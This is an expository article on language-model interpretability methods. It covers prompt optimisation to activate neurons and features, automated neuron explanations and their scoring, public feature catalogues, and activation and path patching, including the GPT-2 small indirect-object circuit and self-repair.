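The first prompt is close to ordinary English, and the last is mostly nonsense. Researchers need more than one prompt to see which words recur. Here "not", "escaped", "entirely" and "un" appear in all three, which suggests they matter more to this neuron than the other words.

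The target can also be a logit. When Thompson and colleagues maximised the logit of a word such as "dog", they banned prompts containing the word, because otherwise the search often produced prompts that just repeated it.

### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues studied one neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B in more detail, running EPO on it 60 times from different random prompts. Activations above 5 almost always came from phrases that introduce an example, including "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and the Spanish "ejemplo". One fairly natural prompt, "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example", produced an activation of 7.34.

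The search also found inputs that people rarely write. The neuron responds to misspellings such as "exmaple", and several example phrases in a row, as in "ie for example", activate it more strongly than one. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases whose effects add up, which would be hard to see in a corpus because writers normally use only one at a time. At a cross-entropy of about 4, which is ordinary for real text, the constructed prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the 64 top-activating examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile.

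The highest activation ranged from 2.4 in the worst run to 10.2 in the best, so a researcher who ran EPO only once could have missed the pattern. The search also gives little information about weaker activations. Many unrelated prompts activate this neuron at values up to 5, so the label "example neuron" describes only the top of its range.

### Scores on learned features

In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 205 learned features from two open models, Gemma-2-2B and a Llama model. They chose features that differ in how often they fire, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. EPO changes one token at a time, so it can get stuck when a better prompt requires changing several together. They therefore added two variants that make larger changes. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o rewrites the current prompts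 every 50 rounds. In EPO-Inpainting, every 15 rounds the program keeps the tokens with the highest activations and a random selection of the others, and a second language model fills in the rest.

They counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The table gives the share of features on which each method reached a higher activation than the alternative in the column heading.

| Method | Beat top corpus examples | Beat GPT-4o | Beat EPO |
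|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 96.9% | 98.6% | 60.0% |
| EPO-Assist | 94.9% | 98.7% | 57.0% |
| EPO | 95.1% | 97.3% | – |
| GCG | 68.8% | 82.1% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 17.3% | – | 2.7% |

GPT-4o alone did poorly even though it had each feature's description and top-activating examples. One feature had a misleading description and fired mostly on the number "1", which the EPO methods found and GPT-4o did not.

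The upper limit of 9 is generous. The third prompt in the EPO table above has a cross-entropy of 9.6, although the two figures come from different models and aren't strictly comparable. In a stricter test, Thompson and colleagues took random directions in Pythia's residual stream and allowed only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6. EPO did slightly worse than a search of 100 million tokens under this limit, but clearly better without it. The choice of targets may explain part of the difference, but EPO's advantage over a corpus depends on how much unnatural text one accepts. The test also shows that a strongly activating prompt exists even for a direction that probably has no meaning.

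*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) first builds prompts by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and keeps the prompts that activate the feature most. It then improves them by swapping tokens, using gradients to rank the swaps in some rounds and drawing them from the model's predictions in others. It keeps three groups of prompts separate so that they don't all converge on the same solution. On 486 learned features of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of features and than EPO on 78.6%.

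In this comparison GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of features, the reverse of the ContextBench result. The ranking of methods depends heavily on how the comparison is set up. Cardoso and colleagues scored activation alone, with no limit on cross-entropy. They also ran GCG on six separate prompts and took the best, whereas EPO's prompts tend to become variations of one another. They gave EPO 50 rounds, compared with 300 in the original experiments.

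The researchers also generated new token swaps for existing prompts and checked which ones raised the activation. Among the shortlisted tokens, those with the best gradient scores were hardly more likely to raise it than the rest, although they accounted for a disproportionate share of the largest gains. This is why the program has to test its candidates, and why ADAPT doesn't rely on gradients alone.

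Cardoso and colleagues also question whether the text needs to be fluent. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations. Three raters judged on a five-point scale how clearly the prompts for 60 features showed the right pattern, and the penalty made no significant difference to their ratings. Ratings of GCG prompts correlated with activation at 0.645, and raters scored ADAPT's prompts higher than GCG's. But one rater was an author, and all three could see a description of the feature and its top-activating examples. They were recognising a pattern they already knew, which is easier than working one out from the prompt. Unlike participants in the image experiments, they did not have to predict activations on new inputs.

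### Inputs that no corpus contains

The main argument for constructing inputs is that they aren't limited to text that appears in a corpus, as the "example" neuron's doubled phrases show. In ContextBench, one feature's top corpus examples were mostly about recent celebrities, but the EPO methods activated it more strongly with prompts that named famous people from the past. A constructed prompt can also separate two things that always occur together in a corpus, such as a topic and the language of the texts about it.

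Optimisation can also produce inputs that combine concepts that rarely occur together. Cardoso and colleagues optimised prompts to activate two features at once, including a pair for the Marvel films and magnets. The prompt for that pair contained "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. The approach fails when the two features need different tokens at the same position.

The problem that Geirhos and colleagues found in images remains. A fluency penalty makes the text more natural, but it does not ensure that the text activates the node in the same way as ordinary text. Thompson and colleagues would like future versions to look for prompts that activate the same node through different earlier nodes, which would at least show how many routes there are.

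Computing time also limits where the method is useful. One pass over a corpus can find activating inputs for thousands of nodes, but each constructed input needs its own search. EPO took about 200 seconds per run on a single GPU, so the 60 runs on the "example" neuron add up to more than three hours. One run for each of the roughly 20,000 neurons in a single layer of Pythia-12B would take about 47 days.

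## Turning examples into written explanations and catalogues

Once the top-activating passages have been collected, someone has to read them and describe the pattern. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons. At 3.6 minutes each, the pace of an expert annotator in a later study, describing them all would take more than 18,000 hours. Since 2023, researchers have mostly used other language models to write the descriptions, which then need to be checked.

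### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure that most later work builds on. It has three steps:

1. Explain. Show GPT-4 the passages that activate a neuron most, as a list of tokens with their activations rescaled to run from 0 to 10. GPT-4 writes a short explanation of what the neuron fires on.
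2. Simulate. Give GPT-4 the explanation and some test passages, but not the real activations. It predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
3. Score. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Suppose a test passage has four tokens with real activations of 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 1, 9 and 0. Both lists average 2.5. Subtracting that average gives −2.5, −2.5, 5.5 and −0.5 for the real values, and −2.5, −1.5, 6.5 and −2.5 for the predictions. The products of the four pairs add up to 47. The squares add up to 43 for the real values and 57 for the predictions, so the score is

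47 / √(43 × 57) ≈ 0.95

The simulator completely missed the weaker activation, but predicting it correctly would have raised the score only to 0.99, because one strong activation dominates the result. The score also doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so doubling all of them would leave it unchanged.

Bills and colleagues also used a more direct test, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the model runs and measures how far the model's next-token probabilities shift. The score is 1 if they don't shift, and 0 if they shift as much as they do when the neuron is held at its average. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a write-up for a university class, explain that this test took too much compute for routine use and that correlation proved a reasonable substitute.

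The results for GPT-2 XL are now mostly of historical interest. The average explanation scored about 0.15, and scores were lower in later layers. OpenAI reported in its announcement that over 1,000 neurons had explanations scoring at least 0.8, but that most of these neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, though its scores improved when it proposed counterexamples and revised its explanations based on how the neurons responded.

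A low score can mean that the explanation is wrong, that the simulator used it badly, or that no short explanation exists. Nodes with a known meaning help separate these causes. Atkinson and Feucht describe a related method, SASC, that recovered the correct description for 88% of artificial nodes built to respond to a known kind of text, and for about 67% when the researchers restricted the corpus or added noise. The test was easier than a real search because the corpus contained examples of the patterns SASC had to find. Still, the result suggests that some low scores occur because the neuron has no short explanation.

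Bills and colleagues also looked for directions that are easier to explain than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the explanation better, and repeated both steps. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions in layer 10 scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons. Both scores came from a mixture of top-activating and random passages. But the procedure changes the direction until it matches a description, so a high score is no evidence that GPT-2 XL uses that direction for anything.

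Explanations also depend on how researchers word the prompt. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* gives an example from layer 42 of GPT-2 XL. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4 described the same neuron as responding to phrases about successful achievement, to conversational idioms, or to verbs followed by adverbs or prepositions.

### High-scoring explanations under stricter tests

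In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored 0.8 or more. For each neuron, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put them into sentences. They also searched a corpus for text on which the neuron fires and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered it.

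Huang and colleagues treated each explanation as a prediction of when its neuron fires, and found a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. These scores are much better than those of randomly paired explanations, but poor for the best 0.6% of the catalogue. For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The test counts any activation above zero as firing, so it is harsher on weak activations than correlation is.

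They also show how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Bills and colleagues scored each explanation on ten passages, five top-activating and five random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top passages all contain "2000", so the explanation predicts them correctly. Only a passage containing "2001" would expose the mistake. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages will.

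In a second set of tests, Huang and colleagues checked whether neurons affect the model's output as their explanations predict. If a neuron represents the year in "The year after 2023 is", then giving it the activation it has in "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They tried such swaps on tasks including converting units, changing the tense of verbs and naming capital cities. Because many neurons may jointly represent a concept, they swapped groups of neurons, chosen by how well a relevant explanation had scored. On most tasks, this changed the answer no more often than swapping random neurons. Neurons chosen using explanations about numbers did somewhat better.

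A small group of neurons does strongly affect these tasks, but the researchers could not find it using the explanations. When they instead chose neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words, the swaps worked far more often. In the first layer, the best 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect.

The causal result is less damaging to Bills and colleagues than the precision result, because OpenAI had acknowledged that the explanations cover only what a neuron responds to. The explanation for a neuron that fires on full stops would be the same whether the neuron helps the model to capitalise the next word or counts sentences. Low precision and recall, however, are evidence that the explanations describe even the neuron's responses inaccurately.

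The explanations can also be ambiguous. More than 30% of them contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. They would prefer a formal language, such as a programming language, in which each explanation has one meaning. The neuron graphs of Foote and colleagues are closer to such a language.

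### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation is slow because the simulator has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that for learned features, predicting only whether the feature is active captures most of the important information, since each feature is inactive in more than 99.99% of contexts. They turned the test of an explanation into two classification tasks.

In detection, a language model is given the explanation and five passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. With the explanation "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", it should pick a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. It should reject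 a sentence about offensive line coaches if the marked token is the word "about".

Fuzzing and detection scores reveal different errors. An explanation that names the right tokens but omits the context in which they activate the feature can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Detection can still be passed by an explanation that gives the right topic but the wrong token. Both tasks include passages on which the feature is inactive. Each answer is short and takes little compute, so researchers can test weak activations as well as strong ones.

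This answers part of the objection by Huang and colleagues, but a high detection score can still be misleading for rare features. Suppose a feature activates in one passage in 10,000, and a model using the explanation correctly judges 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones, giving a detection score of 0.9. In a million passages, it would flag 90 of the 100 active ones and 99,990 inactive ones, so fewer than one flagged passage in 1,000 would activate the feature.

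EleutherAI, the research group behind this pipeline, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 using Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing explanations with the set-up in their paper would cost $200 per million features.

### Transluce's trained explainer

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, kept simulation but made it efficient enough to use on every neuron in a larger model. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, treating each neuron's highest and lowest activations separately. In some neurons the two were related. One neuron has its lowest activations on places in the US Pacific Northwest, such as Puget Sound, while its highest include passages about the eastern Sierra and the east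 coast.

Their main improvement was to write many descriptions and keep the best. For one neuron in the last layer, five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The best described word fragments containing "ab", as in "stab" and "LAB", while a candidate about stability and reliability scored 0.08. The researchers first generated 50 candidates for each pole of 2,000 neurons, then trained GPT-4o-mini on the best ones. With 50 attempts, the trained explainer matched the score that the untrained one reached with 150. For the final database, they generated 25 candidates per pole, and a small Llama model trained to predict activations from descriptions scored them. The project cost about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron.

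On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert, a co-author of the paper, could revise each description after seeing its score, but wrote only about three per neuron. Because the simulator was trained on descriptions much like the automatic ones, its scores may have favoured their style. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with an untrained simulator. Both averages fell, but the automatic descriptions still scored slightly higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.34.

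These figures cannot be compared directly with the 0.15 for GPT-2 XL because the model, the texts and the simulator all differ. The same objection also applies to them. Choi and colleagues scored each description on 20 top-activating passages and five random ones, which would rarely expose an explanation that is slightly too broad. When they used the descriptions in practice, they found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and concluded that they needed a score for precision.

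### Describing a node by its effect on the output

Some nodes are easier to describe by what they make the model write. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that promotes words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways to describe this side of a node:

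- Vocabulary projection multiplies the direction that the node writes to the residual stream by the matrix that turns the final stream into logits. An explainer model then reads the 50 tokens that the node promotes most and the 50 that it suppresses most. This takes one matrix multiplication and no text, but it ignores anything that later layers do with the node's output.
- Token change runs the model on 32 short random prompts, once normally and once with the node fixed at a high activation. The explainer reads the tokens whose logits changed most on average. This does include the later layers, although the high activation may be one that the node never reaches on ordinary text.

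One example is a feature that fires on text about competition in business and finance and promotes the concept of war in the model's output. It seems to help produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", a role that can't be predicted from either the text it fires on or its effect on the output alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions against both the inputs that activate a node and the node's effect on the model's output. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the node according to the description and five that should not. The description passed if the node's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the model containing the node generated text while the researchers amplified that node, then did the same for each of two random nodes. A judge model had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the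 description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Across about 12,000 features and neurons from four models, descriptions based on top-activating examples usually did better on the input test, and the two output methods did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining all three sources did better than any single source on both tests, by 6% to 10% for features of Gemma 2, except that Transluce's descriptions did best on the input test for Llama's neurons. The input test is lenient because a tiny difference in average activation counts as a pass. The output test addresses the causal objection, which simulation cannot. The output descriptions also helped to find inputs for "dead" features, which no known text had activated.

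### NeuronScope and SAEExplainer

Every method so far writes one description per node or pole, which works poorly for polysemantic neurons. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits the description into several. A language model first lists everything a neuron's top-activating passages might have in common, and a second model breaks this list into single conditions. A clustering program then groups the conditions that mean nearly the same thing. Each group becomes a separate explanation, which another model rewrites over about five rounds, using the earlier versions and how well each predicted the neuron's activations.

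The figures below are averages over the four layers that they tested in each model.

| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Rewriting the explanations gives a consistent gain across layers. The table does not show whether splitting a neuron helps, because both versions split it in the same way. The number of meanings found also depends on how finely the program clusters the conditions, so Llama's neurons may not actually have twice as many meanings as Gemma's. The method would also miss a meaning that appears only at weaker activations, because it starts from the strongest ones.

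*SAEExplainer* uses activations to train the explainer itself. The researchers add the feature's direction to the explainer's residual stream, at a placeholder token in the prompt, and train it to describe that direction in words without seeing any example passages. The explainer first learns to imitate existing labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of learned features. It then writes several explanations for each new feature, and a second model writes texts to fit each explanation. The researchers run the original network on those texts and score each explanation by the highest activation that any of its texts produces. Finally, they train the explainer to prefer its best explanation to one that sounded plausible but scored clearly lower. They carried out two rounds of this.

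The test measured how reliably a language model could use an explanation to write text that activates the feature. The table compares, in percent, SAEExplainer's explanations with those by three other models available through Neuronpedia.

| Model and layer | GPT-4o-mini (default) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, first layer tested | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
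| Gemma-2-9B, second | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, first | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 53.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B, second | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 26.6 |

SAEExplainer has an advantage here because the measure is close to the one it was trained on. It still came first in five of six layers on both the input and output tests of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, which it was not trained on directly. Its training penalizes an explanation when text written to fit it fails to activate the feature, which was one of the two problems Huang and colleagues raised. The training does little to improve recall, because an explanation that precisely names one strong trigger can get a perfect score while leaving out most of what the feature responds to. For the feature wrongly labelled as web development, SAEExplainer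 named the Dart programming language and particular Dart libraries. Text written to fit that explanation reached an activation of 135.5, well above the recorded maximum of 80.6, but this doesn't show how much of the feature's ordinary activity involves Dart.

The table also shows roughly how reliable existing labels are. The default explanations, which many users of the catalogue see first, led to text that activated the node between 16% and 38% of the time.

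### What the public catalogues contain

The oldest catalogues have no written explanations. OpenAI Microscope, which opened in 2020, shows synthetic images and top-activating photographs for units of well-known image models, including InceptionV1. Neuroscope, a website by the researcher Neel Nanda, shows top-activating passages for the MLP neurons of small language models. In both, visitors look up a node by its model, layer and number, and interpret the examples themselves.

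OpenAI's release for GPT-2 XL has an explanation and a score for each of the model's 307,200 neurons. For each neuron, it also includes passages from several levels of activation and lists the earlier and later neurons connected to it by the strongest weights. Transluce's database has top-activating passages, descriptions and scores for the positive and negative activations of each of its 458,752 neurons. Because the descriptions are in plain language, Choi and colleagues could build an interface in which users search for neurons by meaning, group them and change their activations while the model runs.

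Neuronpedia covers many models, and its entries are mostly for learned features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues and *SAEExplainer* took explanations from it for features in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Gemma 2. These feature sets have about 16,000 to 131,000 features per layer. Each entry gives the feature's model, layer and number, its explanations, example texts, and features with similar directions. Each automatic explanation is labelled with the model that wrote it, and users can add their own or request another. Visitors to Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* page can search the explanations, or enter a text to see which features it activates.

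A catalogue entry can contain conflicting explanations of the same feature. In Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo explained one feature as "numbers or quantities", while GPT-4o-mini described it as instances of the word "scores". For another feature, a user wrote that it fires on "the" after the word "About", and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a longer description of headings such as "About the Author". Neuronpedia lists no score for either explanation. Both may describe the same behaviour, but they lead to different predictions about whether the feature fires on "the" in a sentence like "About the weather, I was wrong".

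Searching the explanations for "deception" would return features labelled that way, including any labelled wrongly, and would miss features that respond to deception but have a different label. It would also miss anything absent from the passages the labels were based on, as the BERT illusion showed. Entering a text avoids these errors because the site runs the model and reports which features fire on it, though the labels attached to the results are still only hypotheses.

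## Measuring one node's effect on another by intervention

Activation patching is the standard way to measure a node's effects. Researchers replace the node's activation with its value from another run and measure the change in a later node, usually an output logit. The swaps that Huang and colleagues used to test explanations of neurons are an example.

### One patch, step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The experiment has five steps:

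1. Pair this clean prompt with a corrupted prompt that differs from it in one respect. "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark and keeps the rest.
2. Choose a metric, such as the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris".
3. Run the model on both prompts. Record the metric each time, and store the activations from the clean prompt.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one node's activation with the stored clean value. Later nodes respond to the change as they normally would.
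5. Record the metric, then repeat for other nodes.

The usual summary is a normalised effect:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after the patch. The effect is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75, so patching this one activation restores three quarters of the difference between the prompts. A node with no influence scores 0. The scores of several nodes can add up to more than 1, and a single score can exceed 1, so the scores are not shares of a whole. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reran a sentiment experiment on seven models. In one of them, copying the whole state at the adjective and verb positions restored about 120% of the difference.

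The choice of prompts determines which nodes the experiment can find. Patching between the Colosseum and Louvre prompts finds nodes that carry information about the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would find nodes that carry the language of the text. Neither pair would reveal a node that activates the same way on both prompts in the pair, even if the model can't answer without that node.

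The choice of metric also affects how important a node appears. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference because nodes contribute to logits by addition. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the MLP blocks at the last token of a prompt's subject looked more important in GPT-2 XL when measured by probability than by logit difference. The logit difference can also mislead, because the model is usually confident in the wrong answer on the corrupted prompt. A patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like a partial recovery.

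### Sufficient or necessary

Denoising copies a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether the node is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the node is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two tests can give opposite results for the same node.

Suppose two nodes, A and B, determine an output that is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't. Both nodes are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

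| How A and B combine | Output after restoring A in the corrupted run | Output after corrupting A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| AND: the output needs both | 0, because B is still off | 0, because A is now off |
| OR: either one is enough | 1, because A is now on | 1, because B is still on |

In the AND pair, denoising makes A look irrelevant and noising shows that it matters. In the OR pair it is the other way round.

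A denoising patch can also restore the output without revealing earlier nodes in the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean activation already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Noising finds both the head and the neuron, because corrupting either one disrupts the completion.

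Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the gap between the two measurements as an interaction effect:

clean − (A restored in corrupted run) − (A corrupted in clean run) + corrupted

The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the AND pair and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR pair. The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus this interaction.

The gap can change which nodes look important. When the researchers ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by both measures, the rankings were almost identical on subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ by one word (a correlation of 0.996). On a task about two named people, described below, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. The direction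 of patching matters less when the prompts are similar, but similar prompts also vary fewer of the things a circuit may depend on.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation also tests whether a node is necessary, but the replacement value doesn't have to come from a matched prompt. Zero ablation sets the node's activation to zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another input. Noising is resample ablation with a matched prompt as the other input.

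Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a node's activation. If a node's activation is around 4 on all text, later nodes may depend on that constant, and zero ablation removes it along with any information the node carries about the prompt. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results, and instead replaced activations with their averages over a dataset. Averaging keeps what is constant across the dataset and removes what varies. The paper's task depended on one name occurring twice, so an average over such sentences would still have contained the information that a name was repeated. The paper therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

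*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places all three kinds of ablation on one scale. For a matched pair of prompts, the node's activation on the clean prompt counts as +1 and its activation on the other prompt as −1. If these activations are 5 and 1, their midpoint, 3, counts as 0. A dataset average of 4 is then at +0.5, so mean ablation removes only a quarter of the difference between the prompts. An activation of zero is at −1.5, so zero ablation pushes the node further than swapping the prompts would. The strength of mean and zero ablation therefore varies from pair to pair without the researcher choosing it.

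Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching from a matched prompt in most situations, because this changes one property at a time and tends to keep activations closer to those the model normally produces. Researchers who use values from unmatched prompts need to average over them, because the effect can vary with the replacement. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) drew replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied substantially from one replacement to the next.

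### Path patching

After an ordinary patch, every later node can respond, so the measured change is the total effect, which includes every route from the patched node to the output. The direct effect is the change that remains when all other nodes keep their original activations. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because early layers act mainly through later ones.

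Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, measures the effect that one node (the sender) has through its connection to another (the receiver). For attention heads it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a changed prompt, and store the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender set to its value from the changed prompt and every other head held at its original value. Record what the receiver computes from this.
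3. Run the original prompt once more with the receiver set to the recorded value. Let everything after it respond, and measure the change in the metric.

Holding the other heads fixed prevents the sender from affecting the receiver through them. The MLP blocks can still change in step 2, so a "direct" route in this study may pass through one. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits.

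Heimersheim and Nanda describe two circuits that ordinary patching cannot distinguish. In the first, node A affects the output only through node B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B takes input from A and amplifies or dampens the result. Patching only the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second circuit.

### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

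Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the indirect object minus the logit of the subject, "John" in this example. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. The corrupted sentences used for patching had three unrelated names.

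One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads do roughly this. They sorted the 26 heads into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
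| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | final "to" | Reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
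| Backup name movers | 8 | final "to" | Supply the name if the name movers are ablated |

The researchers worked backwards from the output, first patching the direct route from each head to the logits. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 greatly reduced the logit difference, and patching two others greatly increased it. The first three attended strongly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. To check whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers fed each one the residual stream from a name's position and calculated which tokens its output would promote. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

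The next step was to find what makes the name movers attend to "Mary". An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query, computed at the position it writes to, with a key from each position it can read. Patching the routes from earlier heads to the name movers' queries identified four S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four together made the name movers attend more to the first "John".

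The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John" and might pass on the name itself or the position where it first occurred. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues patched in activations from sentences where the name, the position or both were reversed. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 with the name reversed, to −0.99 with the position reversed and to −3.16 with both. Both signals affect the output, but position has the larger effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), which uses the same task, describes the dominant signal as marking which name in the opening clause to avoid, the first or the second.

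Patching the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values revealed two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads. Induction heads, a type known from earlier work, find a previous occurrence of the current token and attend to the token after it. They need information from previous-token heads, and path patching to the induction heads' keys revealed two previous-token heads. A similar search on the S-inhibition heads' keys revealed three more heads with less distinct attention patterns.

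To test whether the duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position signal, the researchers patched in those heads' outputs from sentences with the names in different positions. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the names but keeping their positions produced less than 8% of that drop.

With everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, the 26 heads retained 87% of the logit difference, though the circuit did less well on a stricter test of completeness. If the model relies on repetition, as this account holds, a second "Mary" should make it more likely to choose the wrong name. Inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model prefer the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John". Wang and colleagues concede that people could have found this weakness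 without knowing the circuit.

The study does not explain the role of the MLP blocks, which is its largest gap. Ablating any single MLP block except the first reduced task performance only slightly, but ablating all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task.

Later work supports the main chain of heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) followed the same procedure in a deeper model and found mover, inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads connected in the same way. But which heads researchers find depends on the method they use. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that denoising gives the duplicate-token and previous-token heads effects near zero, because their output matters only when other heads are active. Noising finds these heads but misses the backup name movers. Ablating all 144 heads also reduced the logit difference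 less than ablating only the circuit's 26, so the remaining heads must, on balance, push the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated the three they had already found together, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated path patching on the ablated model, other heads now contributed the correct name. This is self-repair, in which later nodes compensate for an ablation and make the ablated node look less important than it was.

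In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and found that the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11%. The backup heads' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they ablated the name movers while holding the backup heads at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the backup heads cause part of the recovery. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

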